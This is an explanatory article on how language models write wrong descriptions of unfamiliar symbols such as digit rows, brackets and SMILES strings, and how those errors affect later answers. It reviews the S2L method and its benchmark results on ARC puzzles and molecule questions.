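# How language models invent explanations of unfamiliar symbols, and how those explanations mislead later reasoning

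## What it means for a model to describe a symbol from memory

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its input often includes things other than ordinary prose, such as brackets, digit sequences, emoji, chemical strings, abbreviations and terms nobody recognises, all of which are called symbols here. If a user asks what a symbol means, the model can write a description, which is a statement in ordinary language of what the symbol is. If it has no dictionary, program or search engine to check against, it has to write the description from memory. That description can be confidently worded but false, which mainly causes problems when a later step relies on it.

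Suppose a user asks a model whether COC is a gas or a liquid at room temperature. COC is written in SMILES, a chemical notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters. C is a carbon atom, O is an oxygen atom, and letters next to each other stand for atoms that share a bond. The model first describes COC as ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. Ethanol is a liquid, so the model answers "liquid". But ethanol is CCO. COC is dimethyl ether, which has the same atoms in a different order and is a gas. The inference from "ethanol" to "liquid" is sound, but the description before it was wrong, and someone who sees only the final answer can't tell that the mistake happened there.

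In *Leveraging Language-based Representations for Better Solving Symbol-related Problems with Large Language Models*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) turned symbols into descriptions before asking models to solve problems with them. They warned in their limitations section that where no good tool exists, a model may make up a wrong description and then misread symbols it could have understood directly. They did not measure how often this happens.

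### How a symbol reaches the model

A model receives text as numbers, not as the shapes that appear on a screen. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and nearly all websites use UTF-8, an encoding that represents each character as one to four bytes (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025, *UTF-8 Plumbing*). The letter C takes one byte, while the loudly crying face emoji takes four. A separate piece of software called a tokenizer then cuts the bytes into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on that list.

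The list of tokens comes mostly from counting. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the list is full. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Common words end up whole, while sequences that were rare in the sample stay in pieces. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) gives the example of Devanagari, the script of Hindi: each character is three bytes long, so if the sample held too little Devanagari, each character becomes three tokens.

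Token boundaries can also fall inside a character. Didenko (2026), in *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE*, points out that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, has a token that consists of a space plus the first half of a Cyrillic letter's bytes.

The model pairs each token's number, which has no meaning by itself, with an embedding, a long row of values that training adjusts until tokens from similar contexts have similar rows. Barolo quotes an old linguists' slogan for this, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Later stages of the network revise the values to fit the surrounding sentence. These values are roughly what a model has in place of a definition, so rare symbols are a problem because they appear in far fewer training contexts than a word like "cat".

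One kind of rare character has no token of its own, so byte-level tokenizers fall back on 256 single-byte tokens to represent it. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists uncommon Chinese characters, some Korean syllables, emoji and leftover codes from old fonts as triggers for this fallback in Qwen3.8, a current Chinese model. Most of the individual bytes are familiar to the model because they appear constantly in other characters, but the combination is new. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) gives the example of the Chinese character U+2B740, which UTF-8 writes as the four bytes F0 AB 9D 80. If that character makes up less than one part in N of a training text N tokens long, the model may never have seen those four bytes in that order.

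Other symbols have a token, but it barely appeared in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these under-trained tokens. They are especially common when developers reuse an existing tokenizer and train the model on different text.

Other symbols use ordinary characters in an unusual way. C and O are everyday letters, but COC is much less common as a molecule than they are as letters, and it also abbreviates "certificate of conformity". The model can draw on contexts in which it has seen these characters, but they may have had a different meaning there. Wang and colleagues describe the problem more generally. One of their two reasons why models struggle with symbols is that training text contains far less symbolic material than natural language.

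### What counts as knowing a symbol

Prior knowledge is what the model learned during training, which is stored in its internal numbers, called parameters. It does not include search results or a glossary that the user pastes into the question.

Researchers cannot directly read a list of what a model knows, so they judge its knowledge by its behaviour. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count a piece of knowledge as accessible if the unchanged model gives the right answer under some change of wording, instruction or sampling settings, with no hints added. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) counts a piece of knowledge as held if the model gives the right answer a probability above a chosen threshold ε for at least one phrasing of the question, and as robustly known only if every phrasing tested clears that threshold. Under either definition,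 one wrong description of a symbol does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

A model can know what a symbol means by recalling it or by working it out from rules. The four bytes of the crying emoji have no connection to crying except by convention, so a model must have learned that link. But a model that knows the rules of SMILES can work out that COC means an oxygen atom between two carbons, even if it has never seen this molecule and cannot recall the name "dimethyl ether". Extra reasoning can therefore help much more with a symbol that follows rules than with one that is pure convention.

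Memory may fail because the symbol has a meaning that the model never learned. The symbol could be a hospital's in-house abbreviation, or an emoji released after the developers had finished collecting training text. People know what it means, but the model doesn't, however anyone phrases the question. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) state in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* that no amount of computing at answer time will produce a fact the model never learned. In this case, the model should say that it doesn't know.

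The model may also have learned the meaning badly. For example, it may have seen both CCO and COC but mix them up. Inconsistent answers are a sign of this. Aijaz and colleagues ask a model the same question eight times and call a fact "known" if at least three quarters of the valid answers are right, "weak" if at least a quarter are, and "unknown" below that. If all eight answers are valid, a fact is weak when two to five of them are right. The cutoffs are conventions, but the idea carries over well to symbols. Repeating or rewording the question can recover a meaning the model half knows. A single confident description is therefore poor evidence for or against the model knowing a symbol's meaning.

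From outside, a model that learned a symbol's meaning badly can look the same as one for which that meaning was never in its training text. Kim and colleagues call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording would have fixed it and a "confabulation" if none would. They suggest that a confabulation can arise either because the fact was absent from the training text or because the model learned too little from it when it was there.

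The remaining possibility is that the symbol has no meaning, because someone made it up or it is a typing error. No description is then correct, and the best response is to say that the symbol may not exist. Most schemes for classifying errors fit this case poorly. Kim and colleagues' scheme compares each answer with a correct one, which a nonsense abbreviation doesn't have. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* comes closer with a category for knowledge that no human possesses, but the person who invented a fake symbol knows that it is fake.

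A model may be unable to tell a meaningless symbol from one it never learned, since its memory holds nothing useful about either. This makes "this does not exist" a risky answer also, and for the hospital's abbreviation it is false. "I don't recognise this, and it may not exist" is accurate in both cases. Some symbols have meaning only in certain documents. Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, reserves a range of codes for private use and gives them no public meaning. One of them, U+F02B, appears in mathematical text as a remnant of the old Symbol font, where it stood for a plus sign.

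### Hallucination, abstention and reasoning in words

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in the model's input or knowledge. Examples include the claim "COC is ethanol" and a detailed account of a symbol that someone has just invented.

Researchers disagree about how much the word "hallucination" should cover. Kim and colleagues want to reserve it for confident errors, because an expression of doubt at least warns the reader. Under their definition, "I am not sure, but maybe COC is ethanol" is not a hallucination. That seems fair when a person reads the reply. It is less reassuring when a second step uses the description, because a program that copies only the word "ethanol" loses the warning and presents the guess as fact.

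A model abstains when, instead of guessing, it replies that it does not know or that the thing in question may not exist. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer a query, but treats it as a spectrum, with partial abstention in the middle ("I can't answer the question, but I suppose..."). The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour, also count a reply that points out a problem with the question, but not a direct answer without enough caveats. A hedged guess can count as abstention in one test and as a wrong answer in another, so abstention rates from different tests may not be comparable.

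Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Developers can train a model to do this, or a user can ask for it with a line like "Let's think step by step". A model reasoning this way can produce a false description of a symbol without being asked for a description. If it starts with "COC is ethanol, so...", it has described the symbol and relied on that description in the same reply.

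### Wrong, incomplete, and right by luck

A description can also be true but leave out what the task needs. "COC is a small molecule that contains oxygen" is true, but it doesn't help decide whether the substance is a gas or a liquid. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a table lists a country as SWE and the description expands this to "Sweden", which is correct but is the wrong answer if the question requires the entry exactly as printed. An incomplete description does less damage when the original symbol is still in view, because the model can go back to it for the missing detail. A false description is harder to recover from, because it conflicts with the symbol and the model has to choose between them.

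A model can still answer correctly after a false description. In one example from Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 was asked whether the molecule FC(Br)C(F)(F)F passes from the blood into the brain. Given only the string, it wrongly answered no. It correctly answered yes when given the added description that the string represents halothane, a general anaesthetic. The molecule is not halothane, which has a chlorine atom where this one has a fourth fluorine, but the paper presents the example as a success for its method. A single example isn't enough to tell whether the description was close enough to help or the model got lucky.

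A model can also describe a symbol correctly and then make an arithmetic error. Counting wrong descriptions and wrong answers therefore doesn't show how much harm the descriptions do or what caused the wrong answers. Testing whether a description caused an error requires running the same model on the same problem with and without it. If the model answers correctly only without the description, that suggests the description caused the error. A further run with a correct description would help rule out the possibility that any extra text causes the error.

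### What a tool would supply

An external tool is anything outside the model that can supply or check a description, and it can be very simple. Wang and colleagues use a few lines of code that turn a table row into "rank: 1; nation: SWE", a dictionary of emoji names, and a translator from SMILES to chemical names. A web search would also count. With any of these tools, the description no longer depends on the memory of the model that has to solve the problem.

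They can still make mistakes. The code follows a fixed rule and the dictionary looks up an entry, but the chemical translator is a neural network trained for that one job, and it can be wrong like any other. The paper gives "Propionylo" as a sample of its output for CCCO, whose standard name is propan-1-ol.

Often the model has no tool for looking up a symbol. It may run on a device with no connection. A drug company may not want to send an unpublished molecule to someone else's server. Lookups also take time and cost money, which adds up over millions of symbols. Or no reference work covers the symbol, because it is too new, too local or made up. This last case is the worst, because models learn largely from public text and so the model has probably had little chance to learn the symbol either.

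## Number sequences and brackets described before they are solved

Digits and brackets are the easiest symbols for a model to describe, because there is so little to remember about them. They are common in every model's training data, and anyone can check the description of a row of digits by counting. A false description here comes from misreading the row, not from misremembering what a symbol means, as in "COC is ethanol". The error can still make the answer wrong, and the rows are short enough to trace its effect from one digit to the next.

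### From symbols to words

Wang and colleagues call their method symbol-to-language conversion, or S2L. It needs no training, only extra text in the prompt. Write s for a symbol, q(s) for a question that contains it, and M(...) for the model's reply to a piece of text. Ordinary prompting is then:

answer = M(q(s))

S2L first produces a description, d. Either the model writes it or a tool T supplies it:

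d = M(p + s) or d = T(s)

The plus sign means that one text follows another, and p is a short conversion prompt. For digits the prompt is "Describe the sequence of digits using language." The description then enters the question by substitution, which drops the symbol, or by concatenation, which keeps it:

substitution: answer = M(q(d))

concatenation: answer = M(q(s + d))

If a question contains several symbols, the model describes each one separately. For each description, it receives only the conversion prompt and the symbol, so it can't identify which details are needed to answer the question.

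Wang and colleagues offer concatenation because a description may be wrong or leave something out. Substitution makes sense when the description preserves everything, since the model then doesn't have to read the awkward notation. With substitution, the correct answers must also be in words so that they can be compared with the model's reply.

### A block that moves two places

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a rule changes them, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. 1D-ARC uses grids with a single row. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) reports that 1D-ARC has 18 types of puzzle, with 50 puzzles of each type, and that every puzzle has three examples and one query. A language model receives each colour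 as a digit, with 0 as the background.

Wang and colleagues used three of the types, called Move-1p, Move-2p and Move-3p, in which a block of colour moves one, two or three places to the right. This is their illustration of Move-2p, with two examples and a query:

| Row | Raw digits | Rule's output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1, before | 0,0,1,1,0,0,0,0 | Two 0, Two 1, Four 0 |
| Example 1, after | 0,0,0,0,1,1,0,0 | Four 0, Two 1, Two 0 |
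| Example 2, before | 0,6,6,6,6,0,0,0 | One 0, Four 6, Three 0 |
| Example 2, after | 0,0,0,6,6,6,6,0 | Three 0, Four 6, One 0 |
| Query, before | 0,0,2,2,2,0,0,0 | Two 0, Three 2, Three 0 |
| Query, after (correct answer) | 0,0,0,0,2,2,2,0 | Four 0, Three 2, One 0 |

The right-hand column comes from a short Python function that groups equal neighbours and counts them. The model does much the same in prose. For the first row it wrote, "The sequence starts with two zeros, followed by two ones, then four zeros." Wang and colleagues kept the raw digits and added such sentences after them in brackets, because the prose might lose information. Anyone can rebuild the row from the function's output, so they used that output in place of the digits.

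Suppose the model miscounts and describes the query row as three zeros, three twos and two zeros. (Both miscounts here are invented, not taken from the paper.) The counts still add up to eight, so the total doesn't reveal the error. A solver who trusts the description and moves the block two places gets five zeros and three twos, or 0,0,0,0,0,2,2,2. The solver found the right rule and applied it correctly, but the answer is wrong because the description put the block one place too far to the right.

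A miscount in one of the examples can lead the solver to the wrong rule. Suppose the model describes the second row of the table as three zeros, two ones and three zeros. The block then appears to end up after three zeros in both examples, so "put the block after three zeros" fits both. For the query, that rule gives 0,0,0,2,2,2,0,0, which is also wrong. The solver couldn't detect the error from the descriptions alone. With concatenation, it also has the real digits and could catch the miscount by comparing them with the description.

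A puzzle with three examples and a query has seven rows to describe, so a model has seven chances to make one of these errors. If it got one description in twenty wrong, and the errors were independent, it would misdescribe at least one row in about 30% of such puzzles.

### GPT-4's scores on digits

Wang and colleagues built 60 puzzles for each cell of the table below and gave them to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The figures are the percentages it solved.

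| Puzzle | Examples | Raw digits | With model-made descriptions | With rule-made descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move-1p | 3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Move-1p | 4 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Move-2p | 3 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 88.3 |
| Move-2p | 4 | 46.7 | 56.7 | 96.7 |
| Move-3p | 3 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 48.3 |
| Move-3p | 4 | 45.0 | 48.3 | 60.0 |
| Average | | 59.7 | 62.2 | 81.6 |

GPT-4 solved 215 of 360 puzzles from raw digits, 224 with its own descriptions and 294 with descriptions generated by code. Move-2p with four examples accounts for six of the nine puzzles gained with GPT-4's own descriptions. The score fell only on Move-1p with three examples, by two puzzles. The wording of the conversion prompt matters about as much as the method here. With "Explain the series of numbers using words", the average was 60.5%, less than a point above the raw digits.

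Wang and colleagues report only totals, so the net gain of nine puzzles doesn't show how often GPT-4's descriptions caused errors. The descriptions may have led to nine new correct answers and no new errors, or to forty new correct answers and thirty-one new errors.

The code can't miscount as GPT-4 did, but this may not explain the whole jump from 62.2% to 81.6%, because the two conditions also differ in other ways. The code's descriptions replaced the digits, while the model's were added to them. The code's wording was also consistent, whereas the model wrote "five zeros" for one row and "five 0s" for the next. The form of the answer changed as well. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 worked from raw digits and moved a block of six sevens to the right place, but then wrote four zeros after it instead of three. It had understood the puzzle but lost count while writing. A model that can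 answer "Five 0, Six 7, Three 0" doesn't have to write out the row, so it avoids that mistake.

The weaker models' results also make it hard to attribute all the gains to accurate descriptions. GPT-3.5 averaged 37.8% on raw digits, 46.4% with its own descriptions and 44.7% with the code's. OpenChat-7B, a small open model, averaged 32.2% on raw digits, 40.3% with its own descriptions and 33.3% with the code's. Weaker models presumably miscount more, so if accurate counts mattered most, the code's descriptions should have helped more here too. Perhaps these models needed the raw digits, which accompanied their own descriptions but not the code's.

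Even correct descriptions sometimes lowered scores. Wang and colleagues report 36 cells for each kind of description, covering the three models with and without chain-of-thought. Model-made descriptions lowered the score in three cells, and so did rule-made descriptions. The largest fall in the published table came from a rule-made description: GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought dropped from 26.7% to 21.7% on Move-3p with three examples. A lower score in one cell therefore doesn't show that the description was false. The drop may be noise, or the extra or unusual text may be a distraction.

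### Brackets, and a wrong name that does no harm

The bracket puzzles use a Dyck language, a set of strings whose brackets open and close in the proper order. Wang and colleagues showed the models unfinished strings with the brackets that complete them, and left the models to work out that the task was to close the brackets. In one puzzle, the example was "( { }", with the answer ")", and the query was "{ { }", which needs one more "}". GPT-4 replied with three brackets, "( ) )". When names replaced the brackets ("open curly bracket; open curly bracket; open parenthesis" and so on), GPT-4 gave the right answer, "close curly bracket".

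Across 500 questions, each tried with one to five examples, GPT-4's average score rose from 82.5% to 92.0%. Its gain was largest with one example, from 60.0% to 77.6%; with five, it rose from 92.2% to 98.6%. OpenChat-7B rose from 4.8% to 35.7%. The only score that fell was GPT-3.5's with chain-of-thought and one example, from 73.0% to 68.8%.

An earlier version of the paper, *Speak It Out* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), reports that GPT-4 called "<" and ">" "less than" and "greater than" instead of angle brackets. The researchers chose not to count this as a mistake or correct it, and the published version leaves this detail out.

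Calling "<" "less than" does no harm in this puzzle, because the name is only a label. As long as each bracket has the same name everywhere, including in the answer key, and no two brackets share a name, the puzzle in words has exactly the same pattern as the puzzle in brackets. A model that learns that "greater than" completes "less than" will then answer correctly. The names "apple" and "pear" would work just as well. "Less than" isn't wrong in general either, since Unicode's name for "<" is "less-than sign".

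Calling angle brackets "less than" and "greater than" may still have a small drawback. The same preprint suggests that names help because "open" and "close" show which brackets belong together, which "less than" and "greater than" do not. Inconsistent names would do more harm. If GPT-4 wrote "less than" in the example and "open angle bracket" in the query, the example would no longer apply to the query. If it called both "[" and "<" an "open bracket", the description would not show which bracket should close the string. Counts, unlike bracket names, have to be correct because the answer depends on the number itself.

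### Tables, tweets and keeping the original

The gains were smaller for tables and tweets. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 questions about Wikipedia tables and 500 claims to check against tables. Its average rose from 85.1% to 87.4% when it wrote its own descriptions, and to 88.8% when code generated them. GPT-4 also rewrote each tweet in plain English, spelling out slang and abbreviations, and its average on judging sentiment and political stance rose from 87.4% to 88.5%. Tweets are mostly ordinary language already, so a description had less to add.

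They also tested on GPT-4 whether it was better to replace the original with its description (substitution) or to keep both (concatenation). Substitution was slightly better for digits and brackets, and concatenation was better for tables, tweets, chemical strings and emoji. They suggest that the descriptions of digits and brackets contain everything needed to solve the puzzle, while models have probably trained on data like the other tasks and can use both forms. If substitution is only slightly better for digits, it probably explains little of the 19-point gap between the code's descriptions and the model's. The regular wording, the easier form of answer and miscounts remain possible causes.

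### The stated risk and the missing test

According to the limitations section, hallucinated descriptions "may mislead the understanding of symbols that were originally comprehensible directly". The preprint includes the same warning, and the published paper adds a proposal to "append the original information to alleviate the impact", which means concatenation.

None of the experiments tests whether models invent false descriptions or whether such descriptions mislead later reasoning. Nobody gave a model a description known to be false and compared the result with that from a true one in the same wording and format. For digits, a round-trip check would easily show how many of the model's descriptions were true. A few lines of code could expand "two zeros, two ones, four zeros" back into a row of digits and compare it with the input. One could then take the puzzles with at least one false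 description and check whether GPT-4 had solved them from the raw digits alone.

The result that looks most like the predicted harm appears only in the preprint. There, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought and three examples solved 55.0% of the 60 Move-2p puzzles from raw digits and 38.3% with its own descriptions, a difference of ten puzzles. In the published table, the raw score is the same but the score with descriptions is 53.3%, a difference of one puzzle. Only two other GPT scores with model-made descriptions and chain-of-thought changed. With four examples, GPT-4 rose from 46.7% to 51.7% on Move-2p, and GPT-3.5 rose from 71.7% to 80.0% on Move-1p. All three revised scores had been below the raw score in the preprint. These revisions changed the average effect of GPT-4's own descriptions under chain-of-thought from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.8. OpenChat-7B's chain-of-thought scores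 on digits also changed. In the preprint they are identical to its scores without chain-of-thought, but in the published table most of them differ.

The published paper gives no reason for the changes. Its tables also contain at least one clear error. For OpenChat-7B with chain-of-thought on tables, the average with model-made descriptions is listed as 85.9, which is higher than all three of the scores being averaged (64.2, 60.4 and 83.2). I would not rely on either 38.3% or 53.3% until somebody reruns the test.

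### Newer models on the same puzzles

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are now outdated, and later models need much less help with rows of digits. In *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on all 901 puzzles in their copy of 1D-ARC. With plain prompting and no descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 40% to 44%, depending on the sampling settings. OpenAI's o3-mini, a January 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, solved 83% to 86%.

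Accuracy has risen similarly on full two-dimensional grids written out as rows of digits. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of ConceptARC's 480 fairly simple grid puzzles when they were given as text, but only 5.6% when they were given as pictures. People who saw the puzzles as pictures solved 73.0%. In *PotARCin* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, all at low reasoning effort, solved 84% to 89% of the training puzzles from the original ARC.

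Small models can also solve ARC puzzles after special training. In *DiARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) trained a model with 3.6 billion parameters to prefer correct grids to near misses, and it reached 97.0% on the original ARC's public evaluation puzzles. Yile Wang was also the first author of the S2L paper, but the DiARC model works directly on the digits, without descriptions.

Counting is still a weak point for some models. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on 1,600 new text grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5% overall but only 33.3% on the counting puzzles. Those puzzles involve more than describing a row, so the lower score doesn't measure how often the model miscounts, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that reasons well also counts well.

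Models seem to gain little from putting things into words first when the grid is already text. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) had models state the rule of an ARC puzzle before applying it. Scores rose from 42.25% to 42.5% for o4-mini, from 35.0% to 35.25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 8.25% to 10.5% for GPT-4o. The models described the rule, not each grid, so this tests an idea related to S2L rather than S2L itself.

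In one of Beger and colleagues' puzzles, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid for the query. The model had treated the colour numbers as quantities, although digits in ARC are only labels for colours, just as "less than" was only a label for a bracket. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the final grid matched the stated rule, whether or not the rule was correct. The models gave the rule and the grid in the same reply, so this doesn't prove that stating a wrong rule caused the wrong grid.

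The closest thing to a test of description quality uses pictures. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model described each image separately, then solved the puzzle from the images and descriptions together. In one test, ACRE, the solver works out which objects activate a board. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, scored 22.0% on ACRE from the images alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions, and 82.5% with descriptions by GPT-4o.

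Here the solver and the format stayed the same and only the describer changed, a comparison that the digit experiments lack. In samples of 50 puzzles, the researchers traced 25 of 32 errors to misread images when LLaVA-1.5 used its own descriptions, and none of 9 when it used GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's descriptions may also have been more detailed, so false statements may not account for the whole 48-point difference. The result also suggests that the proposed remedy of keeping the original helps only a model that can read it. LLaVA-1.5 had the original images throughout and still failed with its own descriptions, presumably because it couldn't read the images well.

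A wrong intermediate statement also seems to harm some models' answers more than others'. Lin and colleagues' own method has the model describe the change in a 1D-ARC puzzle, pick the matching rule from a list of 18, and apply it. The benchmark labels the true rule for each puzzle, so they could check the picks. Subtracting their figures shows that after a wrong pick, GPT-4o still solved 16% to 17% of the puzzles and o3-mini solved 61% to 71%. After a correct pick, GPT-4o solved 61% to 70% and o3-mini solved about 91%. Some of the gap between wrong and correct picks must come from hard puzzles, which make both a wrong pick and a wrong answer more likely, and some wrong picks may happen to give the right row.

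## Molecules named wrongly from their notation

A molecule's name is harder to check than a count of digits, because naming a molecule can depend on memorized names as well as on the rules of SMILES. A wrong name can come from parsing the string incorrectly, recalling the wrong name for the structure, or both.

### Reading a SMILES string

SMILES leaves out most hydrogen atoms, so the reader has to infer them. In the molecules below, carbon forms four bonds, oxygen two, and hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine and bromine one each. Any bond the string doesn't account for goes to a hydrogen atom.

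CCCO stands for a chain of three carbons with an oxygen at the end. The first carbon has one neighbour in the string, so it carries three hydrogens. The other two carbons have two neighbours and carry two hydrogens each, and the oxygen carries one. The whole molecule is CH3–CH2–CH2–OH. Its systematic name, propan-1-ol, combines "prop" for three carbons, "an" for the single bonds between them, "ol" for the OH group and 1 for the carbon that holds it. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) sets the rules for these names, which quickly get complicated. Cai, He and colleagues (2026) note in *MolLangData* that the IUPAC book on naming organic compounds is over 1,100 pages long.

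Parentheses mark a branch. In FC(Br)C(F)(F)F, a fluorine (F) bonds to the first carbon, and a bromine (Br) branches off that carbon. The chain continues to the second carbon, which carries three more fluorines. The first carbon has only three written neighbours, so it also has a hydrogen. The molecule is 2-bromo-1,1,1,2-tetrafluoroethane, commonly called teflurane, an anaesthetic that never reached the market.

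Halothane is FC(F)(F)C(Cl)Br, where Cl is chlorine. Ruling it out takes no memory of either drug, because FC(Br)C(F)(F)F has no Cl in it.

A string can start at any atom, so one molecule can have many strings. C(C)Cl, CCCl and ClCC are all chloroethane. Chemistry software uses a fixed procedure to choose one of them, called the canonical string.

### Why the false name did no harm

In Wang and colleagues' example of success, the question was about the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain. GPT-4 mistook teflurane for halothane but correctly described it as a general anaesthetic, which both molecules are. General anaesthetics act on the brain, so that description almost answers the question, which may be why the mistaken name did not lead to a wrong answer.

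Verbal clues like this can make a model much more accurate. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, asked GPT-4 whether molecules stop HIV from copying itself. GPT-4 was right 98.6% of the time when the prompt included information closely tied to the answers, such as laboratory activity results, and 62.8% of the time when it didn't.

Misnaming a molecule is fairly safe if the question is about a class that includes both the actual molecule and the named one, but dangerous if the answer depends on the atoms that differ. For example, the SMILES string CO stands for methanol (not carbon monoxide), and CCO stands for ethanol, which is far less poisonous. A model that mistakes CO for ethanol would still be right that it is an alcohol, but could badly underestimate the danger.

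Wang and colleagues show GPT-4's answer only for the bare string and for the string with the full description. Repeating the question with only "a general anaesthetic", and then with only "halothane", would help show which words changed the answer.

The paper also gives correct names for two other molecules, propanone for CC(C)=O and chloroethane for C(C)Cl. The fourth name is the translation tool's "Propionylo" for CCCO, which is propan-1-ol. The closest real term is "propionyl", a group of atoms with a double bond between carbon and oxygen, which propan-1-ol doesn't have. These four names are illustrations, so two errors in four doesn't give an error rate.

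### Scores close to a coin toss

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a molecule blocks the human enzyme beta-secretase (BACE), whether it crosses the blood–brain barrier (BBBP), and whether it is toxic (Tox21). They gave it the SMILES string alone, the string with GPT-4's own description, or the string with an IUPAC name from the translation tool STOUT. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

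| Test | Raw SMILES | With GPT-4's description | With STOUT's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 48.2 | 53.0 | 48.4 |
| BBBP | 40.2 | 53.0 | 58.8 |
| Tox21 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 49.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 51.5 | 52.1 |

A coin toss would average 50%. GPT-4 did worse than that from the raw strings and barely better with either kind of description. Each score seems to come from 500 answers, which gives a margin of error of about four points. Only two of the nine scores clearly differ from 50%, both on BBBP, where GPT-4 scored 40.2% from the raw strings and 58.8% with STOUT's names.

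GPT-4 could have made its seemingly large gains on BBBP without understanding the molecules any better. If most of the correct answers are "yes", a model can raise its score by answering "yes" more often.

Guo and colleagues, whose set-up Wang and colleagues followed, describe BBBP as balanced between the two answers. Their own results suggest otherwise. They list a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, with an accuracy of 0.820 and an F1 score of 0.881. Let TP be the share of all molecules to which the method correctly answers "yes", and E the share it gets wrong. Then:

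F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E)

E is 1 − 0.820 = 0.180. Solving for TP gives 0.67, so the correct answer must be "yes" for at least 67% of the questions. This assumes that F1 was calculated for the "yes" answers, as is usual. If Wang and colleagues' sample had a similar balance, a program that always answered "yes" would have beaten the highest BBBP score in their paper, 65.2%.

Now suppose that a model ignores the molecule and says "yes" at random a fraction y of the time. If a fraction p of the correct answers are "yes", its expected accuracy is:

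accuracy = p × y + (1 − p) × (1 − y)

If the correct answer is "yes" for 75% of the molecules, a model that answers "yes" at random 30% of the time scores about 40%. Answering "yes" 56% of the time gives 53%, and 68% of the time gives 59%. These match GPT-4's three BBBP scores, so a model could get these scores without using any chemistry. GPT-3.5's score of 24.6% from raw strings also fits, since a model that almost always answered "no" would score about 25%.

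Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 did answer "no" too often. In Guo and colleagues' test on BBBP without examples, its accuracy was 0.476 and its F1 score was 0.560. By the same calculation, true positives made up about 33% of the molecules tested. If at least 67% of those molecules cross the barrier, GPT-4 recognised at most half of the ones that do.

This evidence doesn't prove that the gain was only a shift towards "yes", because descriptions like "a general anaesthetic" could also have given GPT-4 real information. Scoring the molecules that cross the barrier separately from those that don't would help distinguish the two explanations. A shift alone would raise accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second by about as much. Wang and colleagues have published their GPT logs, so somebody could do this without running the models again.

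The result closest to the harm they warned about comes from OpenChat-7B, the weakest of their three models on digits and brackets. With chain-of-thought, its own descriptions lowered its score by 1.8 points on both BACE and Tox21, and its average from 52.7% to 52.2%. STOUT's names raised that average to 59.6%. This is consistent with OpenChat-7B's descriptions often being false, but 1.8 points is only nine answers out of 500.

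### How often the names were wrong

Guo and colleagues tested the naming step by itself. They asked models to name 100 molecules from their SMILES strings and compared the answers with the IUPAC names in PubChem, a public chemical database. GPT-4 got none right, even with 20 worked examples in the prompt, while STOUT, a model built to translate SMILES into IUPAC names, got 55% right.

GPT-4 also struggled to count atoms. It scored 8.6% at best when turning SMILES into a molecular formula, which lists how many atoms of each element a molecule has. For one molecule with eight carbons, it wrote C9H10N4O2, one carbon too many. Guo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 struggles because SMILES strings usually leave out hydrogens, the same molecule can be written as many different strings, and tokenizers cut strings in places with no chemical meaning.

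These results make it hard to attribute the gains in the table to accurate names. STOUT's names were probably right far more often than GPT-4's, yet the two averages differ by only 0.6 points. A rough idea of the kind of molecule may have been enough, or any description may have made GPT-4 more likely to answer "yes". STOUT's error rate also undercuts Wang and colleagues' claim that tools have the advantage of supplying "verified" information.

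Comparing names letter by letter is too strict, however. "1-propanol" and "propan-1-ol" are names for the same substance, and a larger molecule can have several acceptable names. GPT-4's true naming score may therefore have been above zero.

### Turning a name back into a molecule

A round-trip check avoids this problem by converting the name back into a structure and comparing that structure with the original. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, did this with OPSIN, a rule-based program that converts chemical names into structures.

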